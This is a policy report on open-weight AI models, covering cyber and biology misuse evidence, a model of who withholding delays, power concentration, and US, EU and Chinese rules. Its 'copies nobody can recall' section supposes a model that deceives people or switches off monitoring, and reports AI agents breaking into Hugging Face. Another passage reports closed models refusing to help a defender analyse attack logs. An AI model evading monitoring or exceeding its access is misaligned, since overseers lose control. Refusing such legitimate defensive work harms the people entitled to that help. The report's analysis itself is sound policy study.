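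Lambert thought the alarm was excessive. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month by early October, and he argued little had visibly changed. Some commentators had predicted an "actual disaster" if criminals obtained a model like Mythos. Lambert believed even publishing Mythos's weights in April would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without transforming them.

At the end of the month, after a wave of serious software flaws had come to light, he revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He mostly stood by it but said he was nervous about it. He had written that the world would be "more or less fine", and now thought this understated the cost and disruption of repairing so much software. He also noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal with Epoch's Firefox exploit, for instance, would still have to get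 people to visit the page.

Two months without an obvious catastrophe is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but weak evidence that GLM-5.3 has done no harm, because companies often discover a break-in late and may never learn which tools the intruder used.

### Help with biological weapons

A language model can help someone make a biological weapon only if it removes an obstacle that would otherwise stop them. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the necessary information compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials and practical skill.

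Models have improved greatly since then. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to beginners, according to Bengio and colleagues. The companies had not shown that the models gave such help.

Later trials compared beginners who could use language models with beginners who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), those with models were about four times as accurate on biology problems done at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of 153 beginners doing laboratory work. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

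Models may therefore help beginners much more with on-screen questions than with laboratory work. But the second trial used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have since surpassed them. People with laboratory training might also benefit more than beginners.

A trial with 153 people cannot detect small changes in the chance of a catastrophe, and those could still matter. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 0.10% to 0.12%. That increase would add an average of 200 deaths a year.

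Some defences work no matter which model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check orders for dangerous sequences. The better these checks are, the less danger an open release adds. But Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it.

### Documented criminal use

The clearest criminal use of open models involves images. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which people used open image generators to make fake sexual pictures of others. Both the harm and the role of open models are well established in these incidents. They are weaker evidence about the danger of large language models, which are much harder to run at home.

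Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious it is. They also report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of that evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses. Since developers cannot see how people use private copies of open-weight models, known cases will tend to involve closed models, even if criminals use open ones just as often.

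Other claims are harder to confirm. Sellers on hidden websites have advertised AI tools for finding software flaws, but Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether the tools used open models. The advertisements also do not prove that the tools work.

The best-known security events of October 2026 also provide little evidence against open weights. Researchers used OpenAI's and Google's models to help find two critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

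Later that month hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). The hackers hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that none of the other steps required AI.

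### Copies that nobody can recall

A model might also cause harm that no user intended, for example by deceiving people or evading monitoring. In the worst case, which researchers call loss of control, people could no longer stop or correct it.

Open weights make a flawed model harder to fix. Suppose 10,000 businesses use a model, and researchers discover that it sometimes switches off monitoring software. If one company hosts the model, that company can replace the faulty version for everyone. If the businesses run their own copies and 95% of them install a correction, 500 businesses still run the faulty version. Bengio and colleagues note that companies building products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including any ability to get around monitoring.

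Popular models can also spread the same fault widely. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that when many products depend on a few open models, they may all fail together. Kapoor and colleagues are more optimistic, because people who can customise models may produce a more varied set. Either could happen, since fine-tuning changes some of a model's behaviour but may leave a shared flaw in place.

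The framework nevertheless omits loss of control from its list of risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, has an interest in this conclusion. There may also be little evidence because models have only recently become capable enough for the question to matter.

The most striking incident so far involved a closed model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation found that the main cause was a research model the company had never released. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, but it meant OpenAI could shut the model down everywhere.

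Hardware also limits the danger from stray copies. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so most working copies will be in data centres, where an operator could shut them down. Small models are much easier to hide but less capable. As developers improve small models, hardware will limit the danger less.

### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Some people can still get a model's capabilities when its weights are private. A government's hackers might steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through a middleman or use a similar model from another country. A volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these options. Withholding a model could delay defenders more than the most dangerous attackers.

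Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this argument into a mathematical model. It treats each group as having a steady chance of getting an equally useful substitute. The probability that a group has one after *t* years is:

chance of having a substitute = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the group's rate of acquisition per year. An open release gives everyone access immediately, so after *t* years the access it has added is the share of the group that would otherwise still be waiting:

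added access = e^(−λt)

Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as government hackers and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders. These rates correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The rate is close to zero for opportunists, who have few resources and would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

| Group | Would have a substitute after one year anyway | Access added by release |
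|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | Almost none | Nearly all |

On these assumptions, release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries. The difference shrinks over time, and after two years the figures are 25% and 15%.

Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with closed models through commercial services, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records private. This is one incident, though, and a closed developer could solve the problem by giving verified investigators special access. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having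 a self-hosted model ready as a backup.

### Why the percentages do not settle the matter

The effect of a release depends on what people do with their access as well as who gets it. Suppose that with full access, defenders could prevent 100 units of harm, sophisticated adversaries could cause 100 and opportunists could cause 20. If release would prevent about 50 units and cause about 59 (39 from sophisticated adversaries and 20 from opportunists), the developer should withhold the model. If opportunists could cause only 5 units, release would still prevent about 50 but cause about 44, so publishing would be better.

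The rates could also be wrong. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at a rate of 0.2, release would add access for 82% of adversaries and 22% of defenders. Adversaries may also get more use out of each model than defenders. Commey measured none of these quantities and describes the values as illustrative.

The release of GLM-5.3 suggests that the assumed wait may be too long for hacking. Z.ai released it within about five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, and Lambert considers the two models similarly capable. But many attackers would have waited longer for a similar model if Z.ai had kept the weights private. The claim that adversaries will get a capability anyway is therefore partly a prediction that other developers will release it, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

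Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, including the permanent harm from releasing weights that nobody can recall. The table's last column shows the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which each policy came out best.

| Policy | When it does best | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through a hosted service | Opportunists would do severe harm, and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
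| Early access for defenders, then open weights with safeguards | Opportunists would do a lot of harm, but wide access would eventually help defenders | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | Opportunists would do moderate harm, especially if sophisticated adversaries find substitutes quickly | 43.6% |
| Immediate open weights with few safeguards | Opportunists would do very little harm, so safeguards mostly get in the way of legitimate users | 6.8% |

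These shares depend on which assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access won in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider one, almost as often as immediate release with safeguards (33.4%). The assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, affected the ranking at least as much as how fast adversaries found substitutes.

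In Commey's model, safeguards that a skilled person can remove are still useful because they deter opportunists. The main set of values assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, which may be optimistic. If opportunists can easily download a version with the refusals already removed, safeguards deter few of them, and controlled access or a delayed release becomes more attractive.

### Giving defenders a head start

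With Commey's main values, the best policy was to give selected defenders early access for about 1.7 years before publishing the weights. This did only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and the delay was close to the longest Commey allowed, so the result is not a recommendation to wait that long.

The head start works only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the probability of this is:

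chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the selected defenders act, λ is the adversaries' rate, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's main values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time, a three-month head start 42%, and a two-week head start 9%. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, more time may not help. With a μ of 0.5 and a λ of 4, even an unlimited head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

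Z.ai followed a short version of this policy when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. Only its security partners had access in mid-August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Z.ai released the weights about two weeks later. By Commey's figures, two weeks would rarely be enough time, although a partner that found a serious flaw on the first day could still have fixed it.

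Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders more time. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similarly capable models became available to criminals. But users aren't protected until they install the fixes, and Epoch's experiment shows that publishing fixes gives attackers clues. A programme that produces thousands of fixes could therefore help attackers wherever updates are slow.

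### The danger of leaving AI to a few companies

Keeping powerful models closed is also dangerous, because it could give a few companies or governments too much power. A company that runs a widely used model decides what the model will refuse to do, who may use it and how much they pay, while open weights let others make different choices. Kapoor and colleagues argue that as more people get information through AI, these decisions come to affect public life, so more people should have a say in them.

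A company could also use its position to spy on customers or shut out its critics, or it could give in to political pressure. Even a well-meaning company may have to cut people off. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for several weeks. A business with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept access to it.

Zuckerberg and Mozilla are among the most prominent advocates of this argument. In August 2026, Zuckerberg called concentration the biggest AI risk. Mozilla compares today's AI companies to the company that tried to control how people reached the web, and says an open community stopped it. Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori. Large companies had little reason to build such models because the language has almost no commercial market, but the broadcaster could build them without anyone's permission.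 The communities that provided the recordings keep control of them.

Both advocates have something to gain. Meta benefits when AI models are cheap, and Mozilla has long campaigned for open technology. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University who also works for Google DeepMind, sees self-interest on every side. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026), he notes that closed companies want to protect their valuations, Nvidia wants many customers for its chips, and academics like himself depend on open models for research. He still thinks open models could reduce the concentration of power and keep society from adopting a single way of thinking.

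Critics reply that much of that power stays with those who already hold it, even when weights are free. Running or training a large model still takes expensive chips. Kapoor and colleagues support many of the arguments for openness, but they expect it to do little to reduce the concentration of computing power among a few suppliers. A developer can also stop publishing its models at any time, as Meta did for a while.

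Artzi raises two further problems. Volunteers can write free software in their spare time, but somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity needed to train a model. He also thinks China's government probably supports its open developers as part of its industrial policy, in which case their success may move power from American companies to the Chinese state. Users with a copy of the weights would keep it whatever the Chinese government decided, but they would depend on Chinese developers for the next version.

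Openness also spreads the power to do harm. Artzi compares a closed model to a pistol in a locked cabinet and an open one to a pistol left on the table. The lock can fail, but it still makes a difference. He adds that governments may find it easier to regulate a few large companies, and that victims then have someone to hold responsible. Commey argues that a release can narrow the gap between the strong and the weak while increasing the total danger.

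An open-weight model can limit a leading company's power only if it can compete with that company's best system. Open models now lag by a few months, which is close enough to compete for most commercial uses. If AI speeds up the leaders' research as much as Kokotajlo expects, the same lag could leave open models too weak to limit the leaders' power. Open developers would then have to stay much closer to the frontier, which would mean releasing the most dangerous capabilities sooner.

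## What have governments decided about open-weight models?

The United States, the European Union and China still let developers publish the weights of advanced language models. The EU imposes specific legal duties on developers of the models trained with the most computing power. The US government has encouraged American open models since 2025, but its officials keep looking for ways to discourage companies from using Chinese ones. China promotes open releases and regulates the services people build with them.

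### The American decision to monitor

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful models with public weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but did not rule out future ones.

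NTIA compared restricting open models with monitoring them and with promoting them. Restrictions could mean a ban on publishing weights, a compulsory staged release or a licence. They might keep dangerous abilities from criminals and slow hostile countries. But NTIA expected them to hinder safety research and push investment abroad, and the dangers would remain if other countries published similar models. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech, as some courts have found for open-source software.

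NTIA recommended that the government monitor each danger by choosing something to measure and a threshold at which it would consider acting. The main early warning would come from the abilities of closed models, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and noted that restrictions work best before an ability reaches an open model, since nobody may be able to remove it afterwards.

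The time the government has to prepare is the lag between closed and open models, which Epoch AI put at four months on average in early 2026. If a rule takes 18 months to write and apply, the government would have to start work 14 months before any closed model showed the dangerous ability. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

NTIA also warned against judging danger by a model's size. Biden's order covered models with at least "tens of billions" of parameters, but Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. The models people use to make fake sexual images are also well below Biden's limit.

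In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

### The 2025 plan to promote American open models

President Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office. His administration published its AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), on July 23, 2025. The plan supports open models because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, businesses and government offices can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics often need weights for rigorous experiments.

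The plan adds a strategic reason, that open models could become global standards and the United States should have leading ones "founded on American values". Under the plan, each developer decides whether to release its weights, and the government makes releases easier, mostly by helping start-ups and universities get computing power. At the time, companies that wanted a lot of computing power often had to sign long contracts with large cloud providers. The plan proposes a market where buyers could buy computing power for short periods or in advance, as with commodities. It also asks NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

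The NTIA's 2024 report weighed the benefits of openness against its dangers, while the section on open models in the 2025 US AI Action Plan discusses only the benefits. Chinese competition probably explains much of the change, because DeepSeek released R1 between the two documents.

### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its duties for developers of these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

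The EU's AI Act normally requires a model's developer to do four things: keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information.

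Lawmakers reasoned that open releases support research and already provide much of the documentation. They kept the other two duties because weights do not reveal what data a developer used or whether it respected copyright. So an open-weight developer that keeps its training data secret must still publish a summary of it.

The exemption's licence condition excludes some well-known open-weight models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open have revenue thresholds in their licences, so they probably don't qualify. Models released under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence can qualify.

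The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. A common estimate for pre-training is:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
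|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Llama 3.1 is well over the threshold and DeepSeek V3 is at about a third of it, although the two models were similarly capable. A model that uses 42 billion parameters per token, as Muse Spark Open does, would cross the threshold only after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or about 50 billion parameters if experts make up nearly all of the model. Pre-training it on 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Post-training also counts and may have pushed the total over the threshold, but Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, could be below it.

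The threshold therefore misses some of the progress developers make through better methods, a flaw NTIA had also warned about in parameter counts. The Commission can correct for this by designating a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model is an exception.

Once a model is in this category, an open developer loses its exemption from the two documentation duties and has the same duties as a closed one. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model from theft, although this achieves little once the weights are public. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

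People who tamper with a model will rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with up to 300 million tokens of further training. Training a model with 42 billion active parameters on that much text would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A third of 10²⁵ operations is more than 40,000 times that amount. The AI Act therefore puts most of the burden on the original developer, while ordinary criminal law applies to people who misuse the altered copy.

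### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026. Three days later Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that the Trump administration was again considering how to limit the use of Chinese models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises the Axios story, officials had already discussed several measures:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively cut Americans off from their technology unless the government granted a licence.
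- Security agencies could publish warnings about Chinese models.
- An executive order could make American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and pay if someone compromised them.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains to act against Chinese open models.

None of these went ahead, because officials who worried about innovation objected. Some of them had since left. The sources said the administration now preferred to discourage Chinese models gradually, through government purchasing rules, public warnings and the threat of the Entity List. One source described this as "slower and more durable" than a ban.

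The day before the Axios report, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month the government could impose sanctions on Chinese companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation.

On July 24 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported that the companies wanted the United States to build its own strong open ecosystem instead. Lawfare counted more than 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

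Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells more chips when more companies run their own models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after publication, but Anthropic did not. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while supporting rules that would remove what makes open models useful. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it would lose less from strict rules than most of the signatories would.

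The next decision favoured open models. In June, Trump had signed an executive order that let companies voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On August 4, officials told the leading companies how this would work. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the government would test only closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills and would exempt American open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) added that open models might have to undergo review later if they made a breakthrough in ability.

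The exemption is easiest to defend if open models always trail closed ones, because the government will then have already tested a closed model with similar abilities months earlier. But those tests would not show how easily someone could remove the open model's safeguards. Testing before release also matters more for open models, since nobody can recall them afterward.

In November, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure that would make American companies that use Chinese AI say so on their websites (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing as new restrictions might. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal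 rule. By then the government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company, despite the distillation allegations.

Airbnb would be among the companies affected because it uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers. It told Reuters that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones through American hosts, which keep the data separate. Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had already written to Airbnb and other companies about their use of Chinese models. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure idea and said that risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own machines. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

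A disclosure rule would also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained", and Composer 2, a model in the programming tool Cursor, is built on a version of Kimi. A rule that covered every model descended from Chinese weights could include products that American companies had changed a great deal, but a company could use a little fine-tuning to avoid a rule that covered only unmodified models.

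### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, and none had become law by early December 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with co-sponsors from both parties. It set out duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of that version, has since revised it.

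The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced their plans on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three:

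| Bill | Who tests models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before each release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

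The comparison lists no exemption or extra duty for open weights. All three bills would still affect an American company that wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model, because each lets the government block dangerous models. An open model that trails the frontier might fall outside the bills, depending on how each defines an advanced model.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Investigators can check a company's records to see what happened with a hosted model, but with an open one they might first have to establish whether the developer or someone who later modified the model caused the fault. If courts held developers responsible for every altered copy, few companies would risk publishing weights.

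Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. If open models trail closed ones by four months, the 18-month delay is more than four times as long as open developers would need to match today's best closed models.

The September accord on safety controls and audits is narrower than any of these bills. It is an agreement between the White House and six companies, so it does not bind developers that have not signed, including Moonshot and Z.ai.

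### China's policy

China's government encourages open releases. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative*, which calls for open-source communities and projects with international influence. It also encourages universities to give students credit for open-source contributions and to count such work when assessing teachers.

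China's main binding rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies must keep illegal content out of their models' answers and uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China.

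A developer could therefore publish weights for people abroad without those measures applying to the release. But companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba also run public services in China, so they need good relations with the regulator. Officials could use that need to discourage a release informally, and outsiders might never find out.

Chinese officials also recognise that open models can be dangerous. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model can spread to the products built on it, and that criminals can retrain such models for harmful purposes. The framework is advisory and carries no penalties.

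None of these documents sets a level of ability above which a developer must keep its weights private. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed were the companies' own choices. The Chinese rules also address a model's output to Chinese users more directly than its potential misuse by foreign criminals.

### Preventing misuse, slowing development and beating a competitor

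Policies on open models have at least three different aims, and a measure that serves one can work against another.

| Aim | Measure that could help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | Test the model with its safeguards removed before publication | Does nothing about models already public |
| Slow development | Limit how fast the leading companies increase capabilities | Developers in other countries may continue |
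| Beat a foreign competitor | Help domestic companies release better open models | Makes strong models available to criminals too |

The Action Plan mostly serves the third aim. If an American company released an open model better than Kimi, businesses might switch to it, but hackers could use it just as easily. The release might also make other developers work faster.

The disclosure idea would likewise do little to prevent misuse, since criminals would not disclose which model they had used. But it might persuade Airbnb to replace Qwen with an American model. If that model were closed, its developer would earn more and could spend the money on training a stronger one, so a measure against Chinese open models could speed up progress at the American frontier.

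Lawfare criticises the American debate for dealing in absolutes. It accepts that the worries about biological weapons, hacking, censorship and data reaching Beijing are real, and calls for examining them component by component. The worry about data is strongest when a company sends its customers' requests to a Chinese host. Running the weights on an American server removes most of that problem, but the model may still give censored answers or contain a hidden flaw, and independent testers could look for both. Neither American hosting nor testing would stop someone from using the model to attack a computer network.

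The goal of slowing AI development has had the least influence on American decisions about open weights. NTIA considered whether restrictions could slow hostile countries, but not whether they should be used to slow American laboratories. The SAFE draft addresses speed directly and would apply to the development of frontier models, which companies mostly do in private. That development is a better target than open-weight releases for someone who wants to slow the frontier, because the releases have not themselves advanced it.

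### What a national rule can do about copies abroad

A government can stop access to a hosted model quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If Anthropic had already published the weights, downloaded copies would have kept working despite the order.

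American export rules generally do not cover software that a company has published for everyone. Congress or the Commerce Department could change this for model weights, but a new rule would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral, which Mistral released through a file-sharing network with no central owner, so a government could not have removed it by ordering one website to take it down.

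Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points, such as before publication or at the data centre. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 takes many chips, and a government can regulate the hosts in its territory that have enough. It could require them to check customers or watch for attacks, which no host did when Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to break into Firefox. Limits on chip exports can also reduce how many copies of a model a foreign company runs. These controls work less well for a model that fits on a laptop.

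An article in Just Security argues that export controls on the weights themselves would end open access, because developers would have to verify who was downloading a model. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. The article recommends deciding whether to restrict each model individually instead of restricting them all.

A national ban on publishing weights keeps an ability private only until a foreign company publishes a similar model. Amazon's Ergo, for example, came out about three months behind the best Chinese open model, so forbidding Amazon to release it would have denied criminals little general ability. It would also have left American businesses that wanted open weights with fewer alternatives to Chinese models.

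The same rule would matter much more in China, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. It would also matter in the United States if an American company were about to publish a model better than any already available for download. NTIA concluded that the success of restrictions depends largely on whether other countries adopt similar ones. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the leading open developers, but only for models they have not yet released.
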